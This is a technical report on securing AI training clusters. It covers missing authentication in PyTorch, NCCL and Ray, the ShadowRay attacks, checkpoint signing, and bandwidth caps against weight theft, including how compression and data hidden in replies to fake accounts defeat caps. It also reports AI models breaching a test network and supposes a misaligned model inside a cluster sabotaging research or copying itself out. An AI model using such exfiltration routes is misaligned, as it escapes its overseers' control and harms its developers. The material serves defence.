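The PyTorch project doesn't count this as a vulnerability, because it intends these features for internal networks only. *CVE-2024-48063*, from the Linux distribution Debian, classes a reported code-execution flaw in PyTorch's distributed software as a non-issue for the same reason. The developers of vLLM, a program for running finished models, repeat PyTorch's warning and tell operators to put the servers on an isolated network.

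PyTorch gives performance as the reason for leaving out authorisation. This is a good reason when exchanging gradients, but a weak one when starting a job, which happens rarely and involves little data. PyTorch reports that a newer version of the coordinator's store completed start-up in 100 seconds at a scale of 96,000, where the old version timed out after more than 30 minutes. If authenticating each connection took the coordinator a millisecond of processor time, 96,000 connections would add 96 seconds on one core, or 6 seconds on 16 cores. Either delay would be very small compared with a training run that lasts for weeks.

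### What the collective libraries protect

NCCL does not encrypt network traffic by default either, and NVIDIA's *Setup* makes users responsible for running it on a secure network. Operators can now build a version that protects NCCL's own TCP connections with TLS. Every process in the job receives the same secret of at least 32 bytes and uses it on each connection to authenticate the other end and derive fresh keys. If the secret is invalid or the TLS software is missing, NCCL stops with an error.

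This protects the start-up stage, apparently including the exchange of details for RDMA connections. It does not cover RDMA or NVLink traffic, so someone tapping the scale-out network could still read the remote keys from the packets. Like an Ultra Ethernet domain key, the shared secret does not identify which member of the job is connecting. It must stay the same until the job ends, and the operator must find a safe way to deliver it.

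AMD's version of the library has a weaker check. AMD's *Environment Variables* describes a 64-bit "magic value" in the handshake that opens some of the library's TCP connections. This value is probably meant to stop separate jobs from connecting to each other by mistake. A number that the sender simply presents would give no more protection than the access tokens in RDMA.

An operator can add mutual authentication underneath PyTorch without changing PyTorch itself. The scheduler would give each server a short-lived certificate for the job, and the servers' operating systems would use IPsec to authenticate each other and encrypt all traffic on the front-end network. Linux's built-in IPsec is far too slow for gradients but fast enough for exchanging addresses. The operator would then have to run a certificate service and renew certificates during long jobs.

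Default-deny rules take even less effort. The scheduler can configure the switches or DPUs to let only the job's own servers reach the coordinator. The rules usually need to permit servers instead of individual ports, because distributed programs often pick any free port. The main difficulty is keeping the rules current. If a replacement server is missing from the list, the other processes wait for it until they time out, after 10 minutes by default with NCCL.

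### Ray and the dispute over its missing login

Ray, an open-source framework maintained by the company Anyscale, spreads Python programs across many machines. Companies use it to train, tune and run models. A user submits a job through a web interface, and Ray runs whatever code the job contains. Ray's *Security* states the assumption behind this: "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." Ray does not separate the jobs within a cluster, so teams that need protection from each other must use separate clusters.

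The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) and two other groups reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale fixed four but left the fifth, the lack of authentication. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argued that this was not a vulnerability "or even a bug", because Ray is meant to run users' code and anyone who can reach the interface already has permission to run it. Anyscale also feared that users would rely on a login and neglect the security of the surrounding network. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication as a second layer of defence.

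Anyscale had documented its assumption and was right that a login does not replace isolation. But it still relied on implicit trust by treating anyone who could reach a machine as permitted to use it. That works only if every user configures the surrounding network correctly. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* notes that many ready-made deployment templates let Ray's web interface accept connections from any network.

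OSV's *CVE-2023-48022*, the entry in Google's database of open-source flaws, still marks the Ray vulnerability as disputed, and Oligo Security found that many scanning tools ignore disputed entries. Ray later gained optional authentication, and someone registered a second vulnerability because authentication was off by default. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that the issuer withdrew this second entry because the vendor's security model did not treat the default as a flaw.

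### The ShadowRay campaigns

Oligo Security named the first known wave of attacks ShadowRay and found evidence of activity from September 2023, possibly before researchers had published the flaw. By March 2024, attackers had compromised thousands of exposed servers in hundreds of clusters. They mainly used the servers to mine cryptocurrency, but many also held private login keys, database passwords and access tokens for services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face. The attackers could also have stolen or altered models, though Oligo Security does not document a case.

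Oligo Security valued the machines and computing power at almost $1 billion. It cites rental prices of up to $858,480 a year per machine. At the highest price, $1 billion would rent about 1,160 machines for a year. The figure therefore seems to be the value of the hardware, not the attackers' gains or the victims' losses.

A second campaign was active in November 2025 and may have begun in September 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some of these servers were decoys set up by researchers, and the number that attackers compromised is unknown.

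In the second campaign, the attackers moved laterally from one server to the rest of the cluster. They submitted a job that listed every live machine and used Ray's scheduler to run their software on each. They did not need to exploit another flaw because each machine accepted work from the scheduler. They also searched for clusters with A100 GPUs and hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring.

Most of the evidence comes from Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting such attacks. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, gives the same dates but credits its account to security researchers, so it adds little independent confirmation. The victims had left Ray open to the internet, against its developers' instructions. A correctly configured firewall would have blocked the attackers, so these campaigns are stronger evidence about careless deployment than about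 clusters with a sound perimeter.

*CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) describes a later flaw in Ray that let an attacker get past the perimeter. A developer running Ray on a laptop only had to visit a malicious web page in Firefox or Safari. The page made the browser treat the attacker's website and the local copy of Ray as the same site, and then sent Ray commands to run. These commands came from the developer's own machine, which was inside the boundary that Ray trusted. Ray tried to reject requests from browsers, but it identified them by a label that Firefox and Safari allow a page to change.

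Anyscale fixed the flaw in Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed it as actively exploited in August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to act. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports that attackers could use the flaw against other Ray machines on the same network. Saglam, writing for Anyscale, acknowledges that every machine inside Ray's boundary is "in effect, authorized to submit work".

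### Ray's tokens and what they leave out

Ray 2.52.0 also introduced authentication. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), Anyscale describes a single token that all parts of the cluster share and check on every request. Anyscale said the feature would be on by default, but it was still off by default the following August.

According to Ray's documentation from November 2026, version 2.59 turns on token authentication by default for clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 extends this to all clusters. In version 2.59, a cluster that spans several servers still has no authentication unless its operator has set up a token. From version 2.61 on, operators can still turn authentication off with one setting.

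Ray's authentication token stops an outsider who can reach the interface but has no credentials. It is much less useful against a compromised server, because every server in the cluster holds a copy. An intruder who reads that copy can run code on all the others. The token never expires, and Ray sends it in clear text unless the operator adds encryption. It doesn't identify individual users, so it cannot limit what each may do. Ray's developers therefore still tell operators to isolate the network.

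Distributing the token takes some work but barely affects performance. The operator has to copy it to every server and every user's machine before upgrading, and Ray rejects any machine whose token is missing or wrong. This is sensible, since falling back to an unauthenticated connection would let in machines without the token, but a mistake in the upgrade could stop a whole cluster.

Operators who run Ray on Kubernetes can get closer to zero trust. From version 2.55, Ray can use Kubernetes accounts and roles to give different users different permissions. Red Hat sells a platform that isolates Ray clusters and requires authentication by default, so data scientists don't have to configure either. The drawback is that both options depend on a larger system that somebody has to run and secure.

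### Who is asking for a file

With NFS, a common file-sharing protocol, the storage system traditionally relies on each client (the server requesting a file) to identify the user correctly. The client sends the user's ID number with each request, and the storage system grants whatever access that user has. Someone with administrator rights on one client can put any number in the request. Storage systems often refuse requests that carry the administrator's number, but an intruder can get around this by sending the number of the user who owns the training data.

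The first improvement is to authenticate the client. *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default* (Myklebust and Lever, 2022) defines a standard way to use TLS to protect the messages NFS uses. The protection is "opportunistic", meaning that a system with TLS can still communicate with one that lacks it. Operators can therefore upgrade gradually, but unless they explicitly require TLS, an attacker could connect without it.

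A server's TLS certificate identifies the server making a request, but not the user. The storage system should therefore limit each server to the files its current job needs. For stronger proof, the user or job can present its own ticket, as in Kerberos, an established login system that NFS supports. Tickets expire, so a job that runs for weeks needs a reliable way to renew them.

Encryption should be practical here even in software. Suppose a trillion-parameter model has a checkpoint of 14 TB, seven times the size of its weights, split equally among 128 servers, so that each saves about 109 GB. At 25 Gb/s per core, the rate in Intel's IPsec test, one core would encrypt a server's share in 35 seconds, and four cores in about 9 seconds. Training continues during this time if the servers save checkpoints in the background.

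A DPU can enforce finer rules. NVIDIA's DOCA Vault software intercepts each file request on the DPU and decides whether the requesting program may open, read or write the file. NVIDIA claims speeds of up to 800 Gb/s and says enforcement continues even if an intruder controls the server's operating system. The second claim may be too strong, because the DPU identifies the requesting program by reading the server's memory. An intruder with that much control could presumably alter the records there, so the DPU would still enforce its rules but might apply them to the wrong program.

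Jobs also often share one long-lived storage password or access key, which every server keeps in a file or a setting. The ShadowRay attacks exposed credentials and showed how easily an intruder can collect them. A short-lived credential that opens only one job's storage limits the damage if it is stolen. In *Security and Identity Management*, part of its requirements for cloud providers, NVIDIA asks them to support short-lived credentials for programs and servers inside a cluster, but also long-lived ones where outside services need them.

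Short credential lifetimes make servers more dependent on the service that issues the credentials. If a credential lasts 12 hours and each server renews it halfway through, the service can be down for six hours before any server loses access to storage. With a 10-minute lifetime, it can be down for only five minutes. Once a server loses access, its accelerators might continue computing, but they can no longer save their work.

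### Signing checkpoints

An attacker who alters a checkpoint in storage can affect every server in a job. After a failure, training software often loads the latest checkpoint automatically, so all the servers resume from the altered model. The altered file may also contain code that runs as the file loads.

A checkpoint in PyTorch's usual file format can run code when it is loaded, because the format can store program objects as well as numbers. PyTorch advises users never to load an untrusted checkpoint in the unrestricted mode, and described the restricted mode as "secure to our knowledge". OSV's *PyTorch* records a flaw that let a file run code even in restricted mode until the developers fixed it in version 2.6. The safetensors format is safer because it stores only the numbers and a description of them, but a file with altered weights would still load as readily as a genuine one.

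A signature reveals both kinds of change. One way to add signatures is:

1. Each server computes a hash of its part of the checkpoint as it saves it. A hash is a short value that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The job collects the hashes in a list, together with its own name and the number of the training step.
3. A signing service checks that the request comes from this job and signs the list.
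4. Before loading the checkpoint, each server checks the signature, recomputes the hash of its part and compares it with the list.

Without the step number, an attacker could replace the latest checkpoint with an older one that also has a valid signature. The loading software also needs a separate record of the latest step to recognise the older file as out of date.

Hashing takes almost all the computing time. If a core hashes 2 GB a second, a server's 109 GB takes 55 seconds on one core or 7 seconds on eight. Signing takes negligible time because the signature covers only the short list of hashes. Running the signing service and deciding what happens when a check fails take more effort. If a damaged checkpoint is refused, the job must return to an earlier one and repeat the work done since then.

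Signing protects a checkpoint only after the job has written it. If a compromised server has already corrupted the weights, the signing service will still sign them as the job's genuine output.

### Computers that control the servers

Each server's management controller, the small computer behind its control port, has more power over the server than the operating system does. An administrator can use it to reinstall the server's operating system remotely. The controller presents an installation image as a disk plugged into the server, sets the server to start from that disk and restarts it. The installation replaces the old system, including any security program on it, with whatever software the image contains.

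An intruder with access to a server's management controller can also reinstall its operating system. The server keeps the same switch port and network cards, so a network that recognises machines by location would still accept it. If the job's key service requires attestation, that check should detect the new software. Controllers can often update firmware too, and malicious firmware can survive a clean installation of the operating system.

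In October 2026, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) presented a demonstration by NVIDIA and Eclypsium of how compromised AI infrastructure could affect a model without conventional security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells defences against such attacks.

NVIDIA requires cloud providers to put controllers on a dedicated, restricted network that administrators can reach only through a hardened gateway server. Every administrative interface must use multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a physical key. Providers must also keep security logs for at least 30 days and support checks on the software that starts each server. Before a new tenant arrives, they must wipe the memory and reset the basic firmware settings.

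A separate network is still a perimeter, although a much smaller one. If all the controllers in a cluster share a password, an intruder who gets through the gateway can reinstall any of them. Each controller should therefore have its own credentials and accept commands only from a management system that proves its identity and has permission for that server.

Default-deny rules suit this network particularly well. Controllers need to communicate with a few management systems but hardly ever with each other, so the switches can block all traffic between them. An intruder who takes over one controller then cannot use it to attack the others. The network carries little traffic, and none of it belongs to the training job, so these checks do not slow training.

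The expenses are equipment and administration. NVIDIA's reference designs already include a management network, but an operator whose controllers share the front-end network would need new switches and cables, or at least strict virtual separation. Older controllers may not support certificates, and someone has to renew the certificates on those that do. The operator also needs emergency access, because a failure of the gateway or login system could otherwise lock administrators out when they need to repair servers. Anyone with the emergency credentials can bypass the normal checks, so the operator should keep these credentials offline and replace them after each use.

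## Whether a sealed cluster needs checks inside it

Internal checks take money and effort that an operator could instead spend on keeping intruders out. Suppose one company owns a training cluster and uses all of it. Guards control the building, and the only network connection to the outside is narrow and closely watched. One view is that the machines inside such a sealed cluster can safely keep trusting each other. The opposing view is that the operator should assume an intruder is already inside, which is one of NSA's principles for zero trust.

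### The case for trusting the interior

Internal checks do little against an intruder who has taken over a legitimate server, because that server already holds the job's keys and its own share of the weights. Partitions don't help much either if one training run uses the whole cluster.

This argument is sound within a single job but weaker for the rest of the data centre. A training server does not need to reach other machines' management controllers or the checkpoints of earlier models, so the operator can block those connections. An intruder on one server still needs a way to get the rest of the weights.

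Encryption also adds ways for a run to fail. Certificates expire, key services go down, and a card that receives a new key late can hold up all the others. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST publication (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), says that hardware in AI data centres already fails daily and sometimes hourly. More security software can also give attackers more to exploit. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the SL5 draft, said in a May 2025 talk that complexity gives attackers more openings, and called for radically simpler systems.

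A rough calculation shows how much protection would justify these losses. Suppose encryption causes one extra stoppage a month that wastes two hours, or 0.28% of the cluster's time. Slower communication might add 0.5%, as in the 5-second training step above. The total is about 0.8%, or 11 hours of a 60-day run. If sabotage would ruin the whole run, encryption is worth having when it lowers the chance of sabotage by at least 0.8 percentage points. The chance of sabotage is very hard to estimate, because victims might never notice the damage and would have little reason to publicise it.

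### How much time a capped exit buys

Supporters of the sealed design would rather focus on the exits, because a thief has to get the weights out of the building. A terabyte of weights crosses an internal link of 100 GB/s in 10 seconds, which is too fast for any security team to react. Through an exit capped at 1 MB/s, the same terabyte takes 11.6 days.

A cap on outbound data can keep working after other defences have failed. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* argues that a cable's bandwidth limits how much data anyone can take out through it, even if they break the security protocols. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB by that route. The limit should be in hardware, since an intruder might raise one set in software. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes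 preliminary limits on traffic leaving the systems that hold its model weights. These limits also help the company detect theft, because a large transfer shows up as unusual bandwidth use.

Whether 11.6 days is long enough depends on how quickly someone notices the theft. If the chance of detection is *p* per day, a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula and assumes that *p* is 0.1%. An 11.6-day theft would then succeed almost 99% of the time, compared with about 30% if *p* were 10%. An operator who does not want to rely on detection needs a much lower cap, such as 1 kB/s, at which a terabyte would take almost 32 years to transfer.

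### When the cap fails

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then trained it on a billion more tokens to recover lost accuracy. Its score on MMLU, a common test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 ÷ 1.15 is about 14. At 14-fold, sending the terabyte through the 1 MB/s exit would take 20 hours.

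The researchers' estimate that thieves could reach 100-fold compression is much less certain. They based it on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, and did not fully test whether the compressed model still worked. A 7-billion-parameter model compressed to 1.52 bits per parameter fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on MMLU, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller model.

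The cap gives little protection if the cluster's legitimate output is as large as the model. Brown and colleagues consider a service with 100 million daily users and a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, which takes up 3.6 TB. If each user receives ten pages of text a day, the service sends out 3 TB daily. A cap high enough to allow this traffic would also allow the whole model to be sent out in little more than a day. One image per user would raise the daily output to 153 TB.

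A thief who used the whole exit would be conspicuous, so Brown and colleagues assume one who hides stolen data in replies to fake accounts. The theft then takes this many days:

*T* = *M* × *c* / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

Here *M* is the model's size in bits, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the number of bits each user receives per day, *N* the number of fake accounts and *s* the share of their output that carries stolen data. With their upper estimates of 200,000 accounts and a tenth of the output, the formula gives these times:

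| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Operators can respond by shrinking the legitimate output. Text compresses much better than weights, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing replies before they leave and lowering the cap to match. It also proposes that the most capable models answer only short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends allowing a message out only if it matches an incoming request. This alone would not stop the thief with fake accounts, who can send as many genuine requests as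 the service allows.

Outgoing data is easier to cap in a cluster that only trains models, because it has no customers, but the cluster still has to send out some data. If 18,432 servers each sent 1 kB of monitoring data per second to an outside control room, the total would be 18 MB/s, so the operator would have to summarise the data inside the cluster first. A finished model is harder to deal with, because its weights are legitimate output if it is going to run somewhere else.

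The cap also has to cover every exit, including any management port that reaches the outside. An insider could carry a terabyte out on a pocket-sized drive. Some secrets are too small for any practical cap to protect. Thiergart noted in her talk that a valuable algorithmic secret may be only a few lines of code.

### Harm that never crosses the boundary

The best reason for checks inside a sealed cluster is that even a perfect exit cap does not prevent sabotage, since an attacker who wants to damage a model doesn't need to take anything out. Suppose someone installed malicious firmware in a switch before it reached the building. The guards would have no reason to stop the delivery, and the switch could then alter gradients passing through it. Authenticated encryption between network cards would expose the changes. The switch could still drop packets, but dropped packets are much easier to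 notice than slightly wrong values in a trained model.

Thiergart argued that covert sabotage could gradually waste a developer's resources and be very hard to detect. She expects the incentive to grow as competing countries approach automated AI research, when a delay of weeks might be impossible to make up. A rival that already has an equally good model would have little reason to steal a developer's weights but might still want to slow that developer down.

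Taps are a smaller danger in a sealed building than in a shared one, because someone has to attach the tap and then get the recorded data out, perhaps on a drive. An insider could do both. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) considers training centres with one owner and one tenant, and still includes sophisticated insiders and sabotage among the threats. It also warns that switches, network cards and DPUs add firmware that the operator has to trust.

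The same analysis partly supports the other side. Accelerator networks lack places to inspect traffic, and the value of lost computing time makes it harder to decide when to isolate a suspicious machine. These are good reasons to avoid checks that depend on reading packets or automatically disconnecting servers, but they don't justify leaving out authentication tags, which network cards can check without understanding the data.

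Even when one company owns a cluster, different teams may share it, and some may run code that others would not trust. Guo and Tomlinson warn that on shared hardware, a malicious program could escape its container or virtual machine and reach the server underneath or a neighbour's memory. The company then needs internal boundaries for much the same reason as a cloud provider, although it can discipline its staff more easily than a cloud provider can discipline its customers.

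### AI models that broke into a hardened network

Recent tests weaken the assumption that few intruders could get far inside a well-designed network. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the network's design had been through threat modelling and a security review, and its builders had not planted a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

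The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were trying to stop them, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A training cluster also usually has fewer kinds of software and fewer users than a company network. The result still suggests that an intruder with a foothold may find a route that the designers missed, and may do so within hours if nobody is watching. At $50 an attempt, an attacker could afford to try many times. The result does not show that an AI model could break into a sealed cluster from outside.

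The attacker might be an AI model already running inside the sealed cluster. Thiergart and colleagues give automated AI research as a main use for SL5 systems, and warn that a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage that research or try to copy itself out. Guards and locked doors do not protect against a model that is supposed to be running inside. A cap on outgoing data still limits what the model can send out, and internal permissions limit which machines it can reach.

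### SL5's sealed network

The SL5 draft combines a very strong boundary with checks behind it:

- The SL5 network is air-gapped, which means it has no connection to any outside network. It can include offices and several data centres, all with strict physical protection.
- Inside it are weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks for systems that need direct access to the most sensitive models. Training takes place here. Only tested and signed software may run, and researchers may not write and run code interactively.
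- Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave. The draft sets no figure, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the threats the operator expects.
- Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers. A flaw in one should not expose the data.

Accelerators in an enclave must also authenticate each other before they exchange data, and encrypt the links between them. An intruder who gets through the outer boundary therefore still faces checks at the enclave and within it.

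A model in an enclave that designs an experiment can send a short plan through the capped exit, and less capable models in the wider network can write and run the code in confined environments. To save bandwidth, the enclave can send only the model's conclusions, without its reasoning. Data arriving from outside waits in a separate staging area for automated screening, and people review what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current screening cannot reliably catch content from a sophisticated attacker, so poisoned training data remains a route of attack.

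Their main condition for the cap is that the protected models must be substantially larger than the outputs that need to leave. Otherwise, the operator needs other controls.

Training across several sites breaks this condition. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. The 2 TB of gradients from a trillion-parameter model would take 23 days to leave through a 1 MB/s exit. A courier who delivered them in 12 hours would average 46 MB/s, but ordinary training exchanges gradients every few seconds. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of reinforcement learning in which sites combine their gradients once a day. They leave open whether long-distance links can ever be safe enough against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices. If they can't, the design may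 confine each large training run to one building.

### RAND's secure inference centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, proposes an even simpler and more restricted system for running finished models. It relies on three techniques:

- Partitioning divides the system into parts that can interact only in a few defined ways.
- Data diodes are links that physically carry data in only one direction, for instance because one end has a transmitter and no receiver. If requests enter through a diode, nobody can use the same link to take weights out.
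- Formal methods are mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification. RAND applies them to the protocols that connect different parts of the system and to other critical components.

RAND says operators could build these centres today with proven technologies. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its judgement is based on the available parts rather than on experience with a working centre. The proofs cover only what the specification describes, so they would not reveal a hardware component that a supplier had secretly altered.

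The security makes the centres less flexible. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access rule out many other uses. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, made similar choices in a design exercise on protecting an AI data centre from a hostile state. Their design has fixed software, no networking and very few people on site, and its users must tolerate delays and interruptions. They see limited potential in adding security controls to a general-purpose system.

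### Why an inference design does not suit training

Inference divides into small, separate pieces much more easily than training does. A copy of a finished model may fit in one rack, and copies can serve different users without communicating. An operator can therefore put each copy in its own partition. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators must combine their gradients at every step, so partitions between them would stop the run.

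Data diodes also conflict with this exchange. A ring all-reduce sends data in only one direction, but around a closed ring, so information from each accelerator still reaches all the others. The network cards also normally have to acknowledge the packets they receive, which a one-way link prevents.

Finished weights stay the same, so an inference centre can compare them with a trusted hash whenever it loads the model. During training, the weights change at every step, so the operator has no hash in advance to compare them with. Engineers also change the software during a run to fix errors and adjust settings. A formal proof about one version may not apply to the next, and repeating it could take longer than the engineers can wait.

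Training also needs more maintenance. If each of 18,432 servers failed once every five years, about ten would fail every day. A design that keeps people out of the building would need either a large stock of spare servers already connected or robots to replace the faulty ones. A user of an emergency-response system might accept a one-minute delay for an answer, but the same delay at every step would be too long for a training run.

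Some of RAND's techniques could still protect the edges of a training cluster. Training data could enter through one diode while monitoring data left through another with a strict bandwidth cap. The sender of the training data would get no acknowledgements, so it would have to include enough redundancy for the receiver to reconstruct missing packets. Formal methods suit small components that rarely change, such as the device that enforces the bandwidth cap or the program that controls which servers receive a job's keys.

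## What adoption would require in a training cluster

Suppose a company owns a cluster of 32,000 accelerators and trains its own models there. Each of its 8,000 servers has four accelerators, four scale-out network cards, two main processors, a DPU and a management controller, so the company has to keep track of 96,000 devices, plus the switches. It wants to verify every internal connection without leaving the cluster idle for long.

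The order of the steps matters because each relies on earlier ones. A key service must be able to identify servers before it can give a job's keys to the right ones. Encrypting gradients achieves little while anyone on the network can run code on the servers that compute them.

| Step | Possible on existing equipment | Needs newer equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory and device identity | Records of each device and its port; certificates for servers | Devices with factory-installed keys |
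| 2. Attested start-up | Checks on the server's own start-up software | Signed reports from accelerators and network cards |
| 3. Closing unauthenticated software | Almost everything | Management controllers that support certificates |
| 4. One partition per job | Rules on switches | Rules that a DPU writes to the scale-out cards |
| 5. Encrypted scale-out traffic | IPsec on RoCE cards that support it | Cards with PSP or Ultra Ethernet encryption |
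| 6. Encrypted scale-up links | Only what the chips already support | New accelerators, often as whole racks |
| 7. Monitoring and revocation | Logs, alerts and withdrawal of certificates | Monitoring on a DPU, which the server cannot switch off |

The first four steps mostly use equipment the company already has and should barely slow training, so the company can start on them while deciding what to buy for the rest.

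### Identity, start-up checks and partitions

The company first records every device, its identity and the port where it belongs, as Oracle does for its InfiniBand service. To test the records, an engineer moves a network card to another server without updating the card's entry. The network should refuse the card until someone corrects the entry. During the first weeks, the company should count how often the network refuses healthy devices, because technicians will be replacing parts every day.

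Next, each server has to prove what software it started with. Many existing servers can do part of this with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records each stage of start-up. NVIDIA requires its cloud partners to support TPM 2.0 and validly signed start-up software. Accelerators are harder to retrofit because their attestation relies on a key that the manufacturer installs. The cluster's operator should confirm that its accelerators can produce signed reports with confidential computing off, because that mode currently blocks direct transfers between GPU memory and network cards.

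Thiergart and colleagues recommend testing a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests should confirm that the host cannot read isolated memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling works well for finding a feature that fails on every chip, but it could easily miss a single altered device. If one accelerator in 32,000 were altered, a random sample of 320 would have a 1% chance of including it.

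The third step is to stop PyTorch, Ray, storage systems and management controllers from accepting unauthenticated connections. To test this, an engineer scans the network for open ports from a server that isn't part of any job, then checks that attempts to join a job, submit code and read a checkpoint without credentials all fail.

A start-up procedure that works on a few servers may be too slow for thousands. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes how Meta tested software for very large jobs before the GPUs were available, using a tool that replaces GPU operations with simple stand-ins that run on ordinary processors. In these tests, one coordination step took 9 seconds at a scale of 100,000 GPUs. The engineers reduced this to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later showed the same delay. The company in this example could test its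 key service in the same way, by simulating 8,000 servers that all request keys at once.

The fourth step gives each job its own partition. Even if a job uses almost the whole cluster, its partition can exclude spare servers and machines under repair. The test is to send packets from an excluded server, using the job's partition key and the copied identity of a member, and confirm that none arrive.

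### Encryption, monitoring and revocation

Whether the fifth step needs new hardware depends on the network. If the company uses RoCE and its cards can encrypt with IPsec, it can begin without replacing them. To avoid storing keys for the whole cluster on each card, the company should limit each card to the peers it needs or buy cards that derive keys when needed. An InfiniBand operator has no equivalent option for native traffic.

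To check the encryption, an engineer captures packets at a switch and searches them for a known pattern from the gradients. The engineer then alters a packet, replays an old one and sends an unencrypted one to a protected card. The card should reject all three and record the rejections. Cards can accept both encrypted and unencrypted packets during the changeover, but the company needs a firm date for refusing unencrypted ones, because an attacker can use them until then.

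Encrypting the scale-up links comes later because it usually means buying new accelerators and because an attacker has to get inside the rack to tap the links. The company cannot easily capture this traffic to check it, so it has to rely largely on the manufacturer's attestation and on independent laboratories. It can still measure how much encryption slows a workload, restarting the server before each test. Asad and Grunseid initially measured a 16% slowdown on a workload where the true figure was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in an abnormal state.

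Basic logging should start with the first step. Revocation comes last because it depends on the identities, partitions and keys from the earlier steps. To test it, the company withdraws one server's access during a trial job and measures how long the other servers' network cards keep accepting its packets.

Tools that find faulty servers can also help with security monitoring. Meta's tool collects traces from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and identifies the one the others are waiting for. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, it identified the responsible server 97.8% of the time. But these failures made jobs hang, which false gradients would not do. Confidential computing can make diagnosis harder, because it disables detailed GPU profiling to prevent leaks.

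The closest everyday equivalent to false gradients is silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. In a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, Meta recorded 37 interruptions from this and other numerical problems. Engineers traced them to seven servers, but some investigations took several days. Meta now repeats identical calculations on individual servers and checks whether the results differ. This can expose unreliable hardware, but an intruder could return correct results during the test.

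ByteDance's ByteRobust system checks for sudden fivefold increases in the model's error or gradients, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). By the time it detects a jump, the corruption has already affected training, and a careful attacker could keep the changes below that threshold.

### How often servers fail

All these checks have to work while hardware keeps failing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of Meta's training run on 16,384 GPUs. It classes 419 as unexpected, about one every three hours, and attributes 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

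Salpekar and colleagues report a newer rate for Meta of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Assuming eight GPUs per server, this is about 40% below the Llama 3 rate of 3.8, but it would still stop a job of that size about nine times a day. GPU memory faults and faulty PCIe devices caused 41% of these interruptions, so many repairs will install a new device that the inventory has to recognise.

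New hardware can be much less reliable. *SIGMA* (2025) reports an average of 5.52 disruptions a day during the first deployment of just over 1,600 accelerators. At the same rate per accelerator, a cluster of 32,000 would have about 110 a day, or one every 13 minutes. The company should therefore run its security checks in logging mode while testing new racks, then enforce the checks before loading any valuable model.

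*The Ghost in the Datacenter* also reports 38,236 explicit failures in three months for ByteRobust, and 97% effective training time on a 9,600-GPU run. The failures cannot all have stopped that run, because there were about 425 a day and the 3% of lost time would leave only six seconds to recover from each.

### Checking replacements before the job needs them

Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs loses 3% to 5% of its time to recovery, or roughly five to eight minutes for each of its nine daily interruptions. If attestation and key delivery added one minute to every restart, the job would lose another 0.64% of its time. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes on their protected GPUs, so the company would need to time it on its own servers.

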